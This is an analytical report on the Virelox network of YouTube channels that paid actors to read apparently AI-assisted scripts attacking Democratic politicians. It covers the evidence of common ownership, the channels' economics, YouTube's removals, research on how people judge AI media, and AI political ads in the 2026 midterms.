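In its August removals, YouTube left up another group of channels that attacked the same politicians but had real people on screen. On 2 September Tani traced 13 of them to a company called Virelox and its co-founder, Caleb Chan. The presenters were ghost creators, paid performers who read supplied scripts on camera while posing as independent commentators. Their channels had about 45 million views.

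A persona called William had more than 14 million of these views. In August he sat at a kitchen table and read a script about New York's mayor in a video titled "Mayor Mamdani Panics as Taylor Swift Triggers a $2.3 Billion Celebrity Exodus", which quickly passed 474,000 views. Omar, a bearded persona supposedly based in New York, got more than 250,000 views for a report on Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her former partner. Julian News Report got about as many for a video about Seattle's "socialist" mayor crying over a bookshop that was closing.

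Tani and his colleague Graph Massara investigated the network with Mason Broxham and Jeremy Carrasco of Riddance AI, a company that looks for AI-made and coordinated content on social media. Riddance sells its findings to platforms, media organisations and businesses worried about their brands, so it benefits from the publicity when it uncovers a network. It had been following this one since June.

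Riddance's researchers analysed the transcripts of 622 videos, according to The Next Web (TNW) article *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. They counted how often each politician came up and sorted the claims by subject. The main themes were taxes, budget problems and businesses leaving Democratic states, and Mamdani was the most frequent target. The videos had about 90,000 comments, though TNW gives this as the number of commenters.

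### Signs of a common producer

All the personas spoke over the same ominous piano music. The music can help in finding channels, but on its own it is weak evidence of who owns them, because anyone can download a stock track and people who make similar videos often choose similar music.

The scripts also repeated the same phrases. Shared phrases are weaker evidence of common ownership than they were when people wrote every script, because two strangers who give a chatbot similar instructions can get similar wording. The repetition supports Tani's view that a language model wrote the scripts or helped with them, but doesn't prove it. A human writer with a template would also repeat phrases, and Chan later said he employed scriptwriters.

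Riddance compared the transcripts in pairs and found 304 script segments that the Omar and Julian US channels had in common. Chance can't plausibly explain so many, but copying could, and one of the Dutch operators gave that explanation for the Alberta channels. Upload times might help settle the question, because a copier has to wait for the other channel to publish. Longer matches would also be better evidence, but TNW does not report how long the segments were. A standard greeting used in every video could produce many matches, whereas 304 shared paragraphs of news would be very hard to explain away.

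Some of the personas' pages on Linktree, a service that puts a person's links in one place, also led to the wrong host. Someone stealing scripts from a rival would have no reason to send viewers to that rival. It is much more likely that someone setting up several personas at once made a mistake.

The misplaced uploads are even stronger evidence that the channels were run together. Personas appeared on each other's channels without explanation, probably because someone with access to several accounts, or to a shared folder of finished videos, picked the wrong one. The videos are unlikely to have been stolen and reposted, because the channels also shared music, scripts and links.

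Together, these signs leave little doubt that one producer was supplying the channels. They do not identify the producer. Nor do they quite establish that one person owned all the channels, since an agency that sold scripts, music and actors to several owners might leave many of the same traces.

### From the channels to Virelox

Chan is a University of Chicago graduate who built a YouTube channel about finance, Casgains Academy. He then went into business helping other people go viral. Virelox, the company he co-founded, sells a service that rapidly creates creator accounts for clients.

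According to Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?*, Virelox posted a casting call in July on Backstage, a website where actors look for work. The company wanted a "reliable and professional" presenter to appear on camera for a YouTube channel about news. This shows that Virelox was hiring presenters for news videos, but the description would fit thousands of channels.

One of the network's actors gave Semafor a more direct connection. He said a broker paid him and that he did not know who was funding the work. When Semafor asked for the broker's name, he replied "Casgains". He had no obvious reason to invent this, and the name is unusual enough that a coincidence is unlikely. However, he knew only who paid him, and someone else might have been funding the broker.

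Semafor also found a tracking dashboard that anyone could reach through a simple Google search. It labelled channels "anti-Dem" and had audience figures for one of the personas. The dashboard is probably the best documentary evidence, because YouTube shows a channel's detailed audience figures only to people with access to the account, while an outsider could have made the list of channels. A company also has less reason to exaggerate on a page made for its own use than in an advertisement.

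According to TNW, the personas' websites all went offline on the afternoon of 25 August, after Semafor had contacted the company. Unrelated owners are unlikely to have reacted together to questions sent to one firm. A fault at a shared web host could also have taken the sites down, but the timing would be a remarkable coincidence.

On 3 September Chan confirmed the details of the reporting, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026), although he called the coverage a "hit piece". His confirmation removed most of the doubt. Investigators had no such admission for most of the earlier networks, which is why many of those cases ended with a list of similarities but no identified owner.

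### Chan's denials

Before the article came out, Chan sent Tani a statement. It described Virelox as an independent digital media publisher that took no political clients and used no synthetic anchors. It also denied any affiliation with New York Reports, the channel behind the Wells Fargo video.

The denial about the anchors matches the investigators' conclusion that the presenters were real people, but it doesn't rule out AI-written scripts.

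The denial about political clients is harder to assess. No one has identified such a client, but only Virelox's financial records or correspondence could show that there wasn't one. The description of Virelox as an independent publisher also seems at odds with its business of making accounts for clients, though it may run some channels for itself and others for customers.

The evidence about New York Reports is inconclusive. Its titles follow the same pattern as William's, but any competitor could copy that pattern from the search results. A shared presenter would not prove much either, because freelancers can work for competing companies. Chan later confirmed the reporting, but that does not show he had withdrawn this denial.

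### Twenty-six dollars a script

Riddance found a second listing, connected to the Virelox casting call, that offered $26 per script. The actor had to deliver the video within 24 hours and supply the camera and lighting, so the company needed no studio. Filming at home probably also made the actors more convincing, because a man at his own kitchen table looks more like an independent commentator than a man at a news desk does.

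Virelox found its actors through Backstage and Fiverr, where other clients hire spokespeople for meat thermometers and ear-cleaning devices. The actor who named Casgains called the videos paid advertisements and himself a spokesperson, though viewers had no way of knowing that he saw his work that way.

Much of the work apart from the performance seems to have been done with AI. TNW reports that the thumbnails, the presenters' headshots and the websites all had the usual signs of generative AI. Riddance found that most of the scripts' underlying claims followed genuine reporting, while Semafor describes the attacks as often inaccurate. Both can be right, since a video can have a real subject and a misleading title, as the Hilton video did.

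Marketers used ghost creators before political channels did. A ghost creator has no existing audience and follows the brand's brief, while an established influencer is paid partly for their audience and may want changes to the script. Julian Ivaldy, an app developer who runs 60 TikTok accounts, told Digiday that the term applies to this arrangement whether or not the creator's face appears, so marketers also use it for people who make anonymous slideshows.

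Carrasco told the same publication that companies using this strategy set up many ghost creators, hope that one becomes popular, and can drop the campaign afterwards. He called the presenters "pretty replaceable". William may therefore have succeeded by chance, as one of many personas that Virelox tried.

### Why a real face avoids the label

YouTube's automatic labelling has nothing to detect in footage of a real man sitting at a table, even if AI wrote his script. The disclosure rules exempt scripts and thumbnails, and a fake headshot on a separate website is not part of the video. William's channel could therefore have followed the labelling rules without giving viewers any indication of how it was made.

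Broxham and Carrasco thought video models still had trouble producing convincing speech straight to camera, so it was worth hiring someone cheap. Viewers' tastes were another reason to use people. When a Canadian channel switched to a human presenter in 2025, one commenter predicted it would gain subscribers because people were getting "tired of all the AI", according to Global News.

Carrasco told Digiday that ghost creators help companies get around platforms' crackdowns on AI content. He called the method "reverse-centauring". A centaur, in this sense, is a person who uses a machine to work better, whereas here the machine generates the words and a person performs the last step.

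TNW argues that a real face defeats every synthetic-media detector that platforms have built. This is true of detectors that look for artificial faces, but the Google researchers' system for finding groups of spam channels also compares transcripts and account activity, so it should be well suited to finding a network with hundreds of shared script segments. It is not known whether YouTube had checked these channels this way before September.

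The spam policy covers mass production and coordinated networks of channels, regardless of who is on screen. Thirteen channels that give similar scripts to different actors fit it fairly well, though a single actor reading a single AI-written script probably would not. Carrasco said that hiring people and giving them fake names was "inauthentic content by definition", but YouTube has used that term mainly for repetitive, mass-produced videos, so a stage name alone is unlikely to break the rule.

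### What a video had to earn

A video covers its cost when its share of advertising revenue equals what the owner spent on it:

break-even views = 1,000 × cost ÷ revenue per thousand views

If the only cost is the actor's $26 and the channel earns $2 per thousand views, the video needs 13,000 views to break even. The $2 is an assumption, between the 77 cents in YouTube's example and the $2.75 to $3.85 that a channel would keep at the American rates Weedon and colleagues report, with one ad per view.

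| Revenue per thousand views | Views needed to cover $26 | Income from William's Taylor Swift video (474,000 views) | Income from 45 million views |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.77 (YouTube's example) | 33,800 | $365 | $34,650 |
| $2.00 (assumed) | 13,000 | $948 | $90,000 |
| $2.75 (lower US rate) | 9,500 | $1,304 | $123,750 |
| $3.85 (higher US rate) | 6,800 | $1,825 | $173,250 |

At $2 per thousand views, the Taylor Swift video would have earned enough to pay actors for 36 scripts, so the company could afford many failures. If the 622 transcripts cover all the videos behind the 45 million views, the average video had about 72,000 views and earned about $145 at the same rate. The actors' fees for all 622 would have totaled $16,172. The average may be misleading because a few hits could account for most of the views.

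The calculation leaves out nearly every other cost, including editing the videos, making the thumbnails, running the accounts and building the websites. Virelox may also have paid for AI subscriptions, music, marketplace fees and a broker. Chan later said that his studio had 97 anchors, editors and scriptwriters. At an illustrative average of $1,000 each per month, they would cost $97,000 for a single month, more than the channels would have earned from all 45 million views at $2 per thousand. But many of the 97 were presumably freelancers who cost much less, or worked on other projects.

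No one has confirmed that the channels earned advertising money. Tani does not establish that they belonged to the YouTube Partner Program, and YouTube's statement about removing them doesn't mention payments. Some had more than enough watch time to apply. If William's 14 million views lasted an average of one minute, they would total about 233,000 hours, far above the 4,000-hour threshold. But YouTube's reviewers could still have rejected the channels as repetitive, and without advertising income, even a million views would not have covered the $26.

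Tani loosely estimates income of tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. The upper end looks too high for these 13 channels if advertising was their only income. At $3.85 per thousand views, earning $100,000 would take about 26 million views in one month, more than half of all the views the channels had ever received. The upper end would be more believable for a larger business with paying clients.

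### Chan's claims about his reach

Chan claimed to have a larger business. In April he wrote on X that he had 106 YouTube accounts running and wanted 300 by May. In a later post he claimed more than 500 ghost creators and billions of views a month. Digiday also cites a claim that the company was publishing 2,500 videos a week for businesses.

Nobody has audited these numbers, and Chan had a service to sell. If "billions" means at least two billion, 2,500 videos a week would need an average of about 185,000 views each, roughly two and a half times the estimated average for the political videos. Short clips on TikTok may collect views more quickly, so the claim isn't impossible. If it is true, the 45 million views that caused concern amounted to less than one day of his company's traffic.

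He also claimed to have learned how to manipulate ranking. He wrote that the algorithm treats a subject as breaking news when many accounts publish the same hashtag within minutes. He said he had tested this nine times and summed up the lesson as "manufacturing news > reporting news".

The idea has some basis, because a sudden burst of posts on one subject often means that something has happened. But nine successes are weak evidence without a comparison, because Chan might have been choosing subjects that were already becoming popular. A fair test would publish similar videos from similar accounts at the same time, with the shared hashtag on only half of them, and count both failures and successes. Outside researchers have not tested the claim, so it is not evidence of how the 13 channels found their viewers.

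### Profit, politics or a foreign power

The evidence about Virelox gives little support to the suspicion among people close to Newsom that a foreign power was behind the network. It leads to an American university graduate who recruited through ordinary freelance websites and boasted about his methods on X under his own name. At least one actor didn't know who was funding him, so a foreign government could still have been a secret client. But the same is true of most anonymous payments, and nobody has found more specific evidence of foreign involvement.

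Riddance at first suspected a political group. This was reasonable, because the network used unified wording on seemingly separate accounts and false personas that imitated a popular movement, both of which Riddance associates with campaigns to spread a message. Riddance describes accounts that seek engagement and profit as a different type, which post a lot but coordinate little. Yet a business that reuses scripts to save money will also look coordinated, so coordination may not distinguish the two types very well.

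Political groups were certainly paying for this kind of work in 2026. Bensinger and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* that a progressive group had paid creators as much as $30 a post for videos about affordability. The Times identified more than 100 of these creators. One, a persona called Drew, complained about grocery prices near Dallas and had nearly 3 million views on a single video. He later admitted that he did not live in Texas and that the posts were "paid for". The $30 fee is so close to Virelox's $26 that the amount paid can't be used to tell whether a customer wants votes or advertising money.

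ClipIt, a company in Riga, Latvia, pays subcontractors, many of them in poorer countries, to cut supplied videos into short clips. *Someone in Latvia is paying people to make Americans angry online* (Mark, 2026) quotes the Atlantic's investigation of the company. ClipIt's promoter said that the purpose of one campaign was "So that republican win in USA", but also that he didn't know what Republicans were. He recruited people by telling them that they could make $100,000 a month, and advised them to ask Gemini or ChatGPT for ideas. ClipIt has no known connection to Virelox, but the case shows why an actor's motives are a poor guide to those of the person paying.

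Tani concluded that Virelox's channels were run for profit. Chan's career fits this explanation well. He had moved from making finance videos to selling growth, and his posts about ranking dealt with how to get views, whatever the subject. DFRLab had judged that the American channels of 2020 were also run for money, despite their partisan videos. Even without ads, popular political channels could have helped Virelox by showing clients that it could make an unknown actor famous. That is only a possibility, but it would explain why the company might keep running channels that earned little.

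The "anti-Dem" label on the dashboard fits either a political or a commercial motive. A campaigner might sort channels by whom they attack, and so might a business that makes videos for several markets. If the company had also been running similar anti-Republican channels, the commercial explanation would be much stronger.

TNW reports that an actor switched from an anti-Trump persona to a pro-Trump one within weeks, which comes close to providing that evidence. Tani describes a similar change by a man who had presented videos for New York Reports, and the two accounts may be about the same person. The switch makes it hard to believe that the actor was expressing firm political views, but it is weaker evidence about Chan's convictions. If Virelox produced both sets of videos, conviction would be a poor explanation for its work, but if another company made the anti-Trump ones, the actor simply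 changed employers.

After the exposure, Chan attributed his work to political conviction. He wrote on X that he had built a "modern media studio" and shared "detailed exposés of hypocritical socialists like Mamdani". The Macedonian and Dutch operators had said their motive was money, but Chan was accused of cynical manipulation, and he probably found it less embarrassing to be seen as a committed conservative.

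The pattern in the titles and Chan's earlier posts suggest that profit was most likely his main motive. Someone trying to expose Mamdani had no need to invent a panic over hotel closures, and a title that contradicts its own video makes more sense as a way to get clicks. Chan may still have been sincere, and his political views may have helped him choose the targets.

### Twenty channels removed

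By 3 September YouTube had terminated all 13 channels from the article and seven related ones for violating its spam policies. Semafor reported that most of the channels were unavailable that Thursday. Some displayed a notice that they had broken YouTube's rules. The owners of others had apparently deleted them or removed their videos, as the owner of the Walmart channel seems to have done in January. The total of 20 comes only from YouTube's statement to Semafor.

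YouTube had found the seven extra channels by the day after publication, which suggests that the connections were fairly easy to see with access to the account data. Riddance had been tracking the network since June without that access, so YouTube could probably have acted sooner. A month earlier Tani had reported that political and news videos were increasingly triggering YouTube's AI spam filters, but those filters evidently had not stopped William. YouTube may already have been reviewing the channels when Semafor published.

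YouTube sometimes treats domestic political networks as influence operations. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 157 YouTube channels that the company terminated in May over a campaign linked to the United States. The channels published English videos that supported one American party and criticised another. Google doesn't name the party or the people responsible, or explain how it decided that the campaign was an influence operation.

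YouTube may have concluded in September that Virelox was a business with no political client. It may instead have chosen the spam policy because it can show mass production without proving motive. The choice of policy is therefore weak evidence that Virelox was motivated by profit.

The terminations did not affect copies elsewhere. Riddance had documented dozens of TikTok accounts that reposted clips from the videos, and some posted nothing else. The accounts could have belonged to fans, people who make money from clips, or the network itself. A viewer who saw only a clip of William was even less likely to learn that he was an actor, since the clip might not show the original channel's name.

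YouTube can enforce its ban on replacement channels only if it recognises the owner. If Chan's figure of 106 accounts in April was accurate, the September removals covered less than a fifth of them, though many of the others may have had nothing to do with politics. Replacing a presenter would cost little at $26 a script. Rebuilding William's audience would be harder, and a new channel would have to qualify for advertising revenue again.

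## Who watched, and whether such videos change beliefs

Viewers of Victoria Foster, one of the Virelox personas, were mostly older American men. According to an internal company dashboard, the channel's audience was 85% American, 80% male and 80% over 55, and Tani reports that most viewers were over 65. The figures for Omar Reacts, Julian Reports and William Reports News were almost the same. Nobody has published similar figures for New York Reports or the other channels that YouTube removed in August, so their viewers may have been quite different.

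The comments give some idea of how the viewers vote, which these figures don't show. Riddance found that the commenters overlapped substantially with the audiences of other right-leaning YouTube channels, according to TNW. It also thought they were mostly real people. Mason Broxham told Semafor that the only alternative was a network of fake commenters too sophisticated for his team to detect. The business paid its actors $26 a script and had little reason to build such a network.

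No study has measured whether the blue-state videos changed anyone's beliefs. Researchers have tested several of the steps involved, such as recognising AI footage or hearing a claim twice, but they used other material and usually studied younger people.

### Views, watch time and comments

A view count doesn't show how many people watched. The network's 45 million views could have come from 4.5 million people who watched ten videos each, or from 450,000 people who watched a hundred each and heard similar stories for months.

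Watch time is better evidence of attention, but Semafor did not publish it for these channels. It wouldn't show belief either, because someone who plays a video to the end may believe it, find the presenter funny, or not be watching.

The network had about one comment for every 500 views, and commenters probably care more about politics than other viewers do. A comment can show that a viewer took a story seriously, but not what they thought before watching; someone who writes that California is finished may have thought so for decades.

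### Recognising AI video

People are only somewhat better than chance at telling AI video from real footage. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short clips each, half of them AI-generated. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Older people and Republicans were less accurate than others but not correspondingly less confident in their ability. The least accurate quarter of participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%.

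That is a bad sign for an audience like Victoria Foster's. But the clips were silent and showed everyday scenes, so participants had no voice or news story to judge. The researchers also ran the test in November 2025, and videos from newer generators may be harder to spot.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used videos closer to news. Its reviewers made more than 53,000 judgments of real and AI-generated crisis videos. They were right 60.3% of the time about the generated videos and 71.9% about the real ones. They mistook real footage for AI in 22.8% of cases, so suspicion causes errors too. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), a smaller test with 87 participants, found 60% accuracy overall. Xue and colleagues note that accuracy fell to 43% for videos generated from text.

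The ability to tell real footage from AI-generated footage would hardly have helped with many of the blue-state videos, because much of what they showed was real. A viewer could have classified every frame correctly and still believed that Wells Fargo was leaving California.

### Labels and warnings

AI labels make people a little more sceptical. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested them on 7,579 Americans using misleading AI images that had circulated online. A label stating that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in one experiment and about 0.18 in another. It had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. A label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

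Labels may also make unlabelled falsehoods more believable. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and Europe to judge social media posts with pictures, and showed only some of them labels on the AI-generated pictures. Labels raised the estimated chance of correctly rejecting a false claim with an AI picture from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were worse at rejecting false claims with human-made pictures, and less willing to believe true claims with AI ones. They apparently used the label as a sign of whether the claim was true.

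This could have helped Virelox. If viewers learn to expect a label on suspicious videos, an unlabelled video of an actor at a kitchen table may seem more trustworthy. However, the experiment used still images and avoided clearly partisan posts, and only 45 of its participants were 65 or older.

Deepfake videos keep much of their effect even when viewers are explicitly warned. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In two, participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe. In the third, they watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. The table gives the share of people who believed the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

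| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession covered by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, 2022 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Bribery, 2023 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Eating meat, 2024 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped a lot, but about half of those who saw it still relied on the video. That was also true of people who accepted that the video was fake. Some may have been judging a character in a story, as a film audience can call a fictional murderer guilty. The participants also knew nothing else about the official, while most Americans who watch political videos already have an opinion of Newsom.

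The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people who see a video of a public figure doing something bad may keep their negative feelings even when they know the video is synthetic.

Evidence is mixed on whether labelling AI videos affects sharing. *From AI labels to trust* reports that labels made AI videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites other studies in which people engaged less with labelled content. Most of these studies measure what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do on YouTube.

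### Hearing a claim again

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements and later rate the truth of some of them, mixed with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones.

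Repetition has a small effect on belief, but the effect appears in people from 5 to 80 years old and even among those who know the relevant facts. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites research that found the effect after a month. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* shows that the effect doesn't require people to agree with the message.

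Seven Virelox accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", according to Tani, and five published videos about what they all called the most expensive home ever sold in the United States. A viewer who followed several of the personas could easily have taken them for independent sources that agreed.

But most of the experiments repeat a particular statement. A video about Target leaving New York and another about JP Morgan leaving make different statements with a similar message. Ye and colleagues cite research suggesting that repetition works only if the meaning stays the same. So the strongest effect might be on a general claim, such as "companies are fleeing New York", which many of the videos stated or implied. *Illusory implications* offers some support for this, with evidence that incidental exposure to ideas can lead people to believe things they were never directly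 told.

*Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites findings that the first few repetitions of a claim raise belief the most, and that repetitions work better when spread over time. A channel that uploads daily would benefit from the spacing, but viewers may believe its claims only slightly more after the hundredth video than after the fifth.

Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which labeling a claim "false" eliminated the effect, while labeling it "disputed" did little. Asking people to judge a claim's accuracy when they first see it also helps. YouTube's AI labels do neither, because they describe how someone made the video.

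### Older viewers and partisan viewers

Americans 65 and over were more likely than younger people to encounter fake news stories during the 2016 campaign, according to research cited in *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults*. *Age Variation Among US Adults' Social Media Experiences* cites findings that older people are also more inclined to interact with false information. The Virelox audience fits this pattern, but greater exposure doesn't prove that older people are more gullible. They may watch more news, or YouTube may recommend more of it to them.

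Party loyalty affects belief as well as exposure. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites evidence that Americans are more likely to believe false stories that criticise the party they oppose, and that they judge false claims to be more accurate when the source shares their politics. A conservative watching William criticise Mamdani would have had both reasons to believe him.

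*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* found that people who reached unreliable sites through a search engine had mostly searched for the site itself. YouTube also recommends videos that people haven't searched for, so this pattern may not hold for its viewers.

### How much AI-written messages persuade

AI-written text can change opinions, at least briefly. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was similar whether participants thought an AI wrote the message, thought a human expert did, or had no information about the author.

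Every participant read a message, so the study had no comparison group to show how much the answers would have changed anyway. The researchers asked about support again immediately afterwards, when the arguments were fresh. They also chose subjects on which few people had strong views, corrected factual errors and told the model to use evidence, which makes the messages very different from a false video about Newsom panicking.

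Older participants' views moved about three points less when the label credited an AI instead of a human expert. But this effect can't have protected viewers of a channel whose presenter was human and whose scripts didn't have to be labeled.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes another experiment, which used text and a large, representative sample of British adults. An AI label made a policy message seem less accurate but did not significantly change support for the policy. Other results are less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author. People can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, which may explain some of the disagreement between results.

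### Why the effects may be small

The viewers seem to have been conservatives already. A man who watches several right-leaning channels probably disliked Mamdani before he saw William, and one more video is unlikely to change his mind or his vote. Techdirt's *The Whole YouTube Radicalizes People Story Doesn't Seem To Have Much Evidence* (2021) quotes similar research on YouTube generally, which concluded that people choose political material that suits their existing views and that persuasion "happens at the margins when it does happen".

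If the AI channels disappeared, those viewers could find nearly the same message in conservative media. The effect of an AI video is the difference between watching it and watching whatever would have replaced it. That difference could be close to zero for someone who would otherwise have watched a human commentator complain about the same taxes.

The persuasion experiments don't contradict this. Gallegos and colleagues avoided polarised subjects because they expected strong existing opinions to limit the effect, and Newsom and Mamdani are among the most polarising American politicians.

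### Why the effects may be larger

A viewer can dislike Newsom and still not know how many Walmarts California has. People see the shops in their own town every day, but someone in Ohio depends on other people for almost everything they know about shops in New York. On such questions, the viewer may be more like Gallegos and colleagues' participants, who had weak opinions about unfamiliar policies, than like a partisan defending a firm belief.

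Repetition could then turn a vague dislike into a set of supposed facts. A viewer who starts out thinking that California has bad taxes could end up thinking that Walmart, Costco and Ford have all left. Even if his vote stays the same, he may decide against a job there, stop visiting, or support cutting off federal help to a state he thinks has ruined itself. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content produced increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences.

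Prominent people can add reach and credibility. When Trump shared the Walmart story, his supporters received it from someone they already trusted instead of an anonymous channel. Human-made material is also not a perfect substitute for AI-generated videos, because a conservative commentator, unlike an anonymous AI channel, has a reputation to lose and usually needs a real event to complain about.

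### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers would need to measure factual beliefs separately from political attitudes. They could recruit conservatives over 55 who live outside California and New York, and randomly assign them to watch the AI videos, human-made conservative videos about the same states, or something unrelated. Several weeks later, they could ask participants whether Target still has stores in New York and whether they would vote for Newsom.

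If both political groups gave the same answers, the case for small effects would look strong. If the AI group believed many more false closures but felt the same about Newsom, the videos would have a large effect on factual beliefs and little effect on attitudes toward him. The researchers could vary the number of videos to see whether the twentieth video still made a difference. They could also include Californians, who ought to be harder to convince if local knowledge protects people.

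Browsing records can show what people choose to watch at home, which an experiment would not. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* draws on the records of more than 300,000 YouTube users. With similar records from 2026, researchers could check whether people watched the AI videos instead of conservative programmes or in addition to them. They could also compare what heavy viewers watched before and after YouTube's September removals, although TikTok clips and new channels would complicate the comparison.

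The evidence supports an effect on beliefs about specific facts more than an effect on votes. Repetition makes claims seem truer across many populations, and few viewers could check these claims against their own experience. But the evidence on repetition comes mainly from experiments with short statements, and nobody has tested whether the effect holds for a ten-minute video about a bank.

### Deepfakes or volume

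Tani called the deepfake fears of 2024 "largely overblown" and thought alternative new media had shaped that year's campaign much more. Others go further and argue that the real danger is the amount of cheap AI content, a claim that needs different evidence from Tani's.

The predicted chaos didn't happen, so it's fair to call the more dramatic forecasts "overblown", but that doesn't mean anyone measured the effect of deepfakes and found none. A fake can also do damage without deciding an election. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a deepfake can strongly affect opinions of an unfamiliar person, which might matter more in a county race than a presidential one.

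One argument against worrying about deepfakes is that people could make the same misleading content without AI. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, discussing *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, objected that content can be cheap to make without being easy to make. If AI saves time and effort, more people will make fakes. The history of these channels supports that argument, but it doesn't show that more fakes lead to more belief, especially since many AI videos get almost no views.

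People can also produce deepfake impersonations in bulk, as on the channels Graphika found. Ground News' *AI-generated political videos are more about memes and money* suggests that most of the makers may want laughs or money, but a video made for advertising revenue can mislead people just as well as one made to win votes.

A flood of fakes could also make people doubt real footage. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told participants that a real video of the bribery confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it to judge the official guilty fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Axios reports a related worry that constant vigilance will tire people until they assume everything is fake. That would be a serious effect of the volume of fakes, and a count of viewers who believe the Walmart story would not measure it.

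## Autumn 2026: the midterm elections and proposals for new rules

YouTube removed New York Reports and the Virelox channels before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Researchers and reporters documented plenty of other synthetic or disguised political material that autumn, but none of them counted stories about blue states collapsing separately, so it is unclear how common those stories were.

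NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms appearing 432 times on 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). A false story about Target leaving New York probably wouldn't count as a claim about the midterms, and some of the 32 claims may not have involved AI.

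Campaigns openly covered similar topics. The cost of living and taxes were the top issues in federal races, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). In California, Xavier Becerra won the election despite an AI-generated ad that showed Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine to choose Becerra as the next governor. In the ad, Newsom explains that the machine exists so that nothing ever changes, according to the Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

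### Campaign ads made with AI

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026, costing about $20 million. By 4 September it had found 164, costing just under $80 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the October count as 220. The count rose by 56 and spending by $57 million in under six weeks, though some of the extra money probably went on rerunning ads already on the list.

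Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads in the September count, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In August Tani described Democrats as politically unable to use AI. Andrew Cuomo's AI ads had angered people in his own party during his failed campaign for mayor of New York.

In September, 69% of the AI-made political ads had no notice that they used AI. By October, the share was over 70% (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for such notices, and an unlabelled ad with subtle AI editing is easy to miss.

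Most viewers could tell that these ads were AI-generated. Amos (2026), in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*, describes one that showed Steve Hilton, the losing Republican candidate for governor, as a gladiator in front of a crowd that included Newsom. Viewers didn't need a label to know that the scene was invented. A mailer in a school board race near San Diego was less obviously fake. It showed a male candidate behind a desk and his female opponent at a bake sale that never took place.

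Sometimes it was harder to tell who had made an ad than whether it was real. One video showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman. Amos treats it as the Pratt campaign's work, while WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* calls it fan-made. The political consultant Mike Murphy told Public that he wasn't sure who was paying for the Pratt videos.

### Disguised news sites and invented people

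Websites that looked like local newspapers also helped both parties. NPR reported in October that anonymous sites posing as local news were promoting Democratic candidates for the House, and that ChatGPT drew on some of them. Chatbots spread such a site's claims to people who never see the odd design or missing bylines that might make a reader suspicious.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently disputed claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud when the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, tested them between February and August. Those claims are famous conspiracy theories, though, and a chatbot has much less basis for disputing a flattering article about an obscure House candidate.

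On the Republican side, One Nation, a group that works with the Senate Republicans' main fundraising committee, ran at least six sites in states with important Senate races. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified them from the disclosures on their Facebook and Instagram ads. The Alaska Navigator called itself independent and named its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. The site's web address dated from March 2026, but someone had used the tool FakerPress to add an article dated January. The Peach State Post, in Georgia, copied a whole story from an Atlanta television station.

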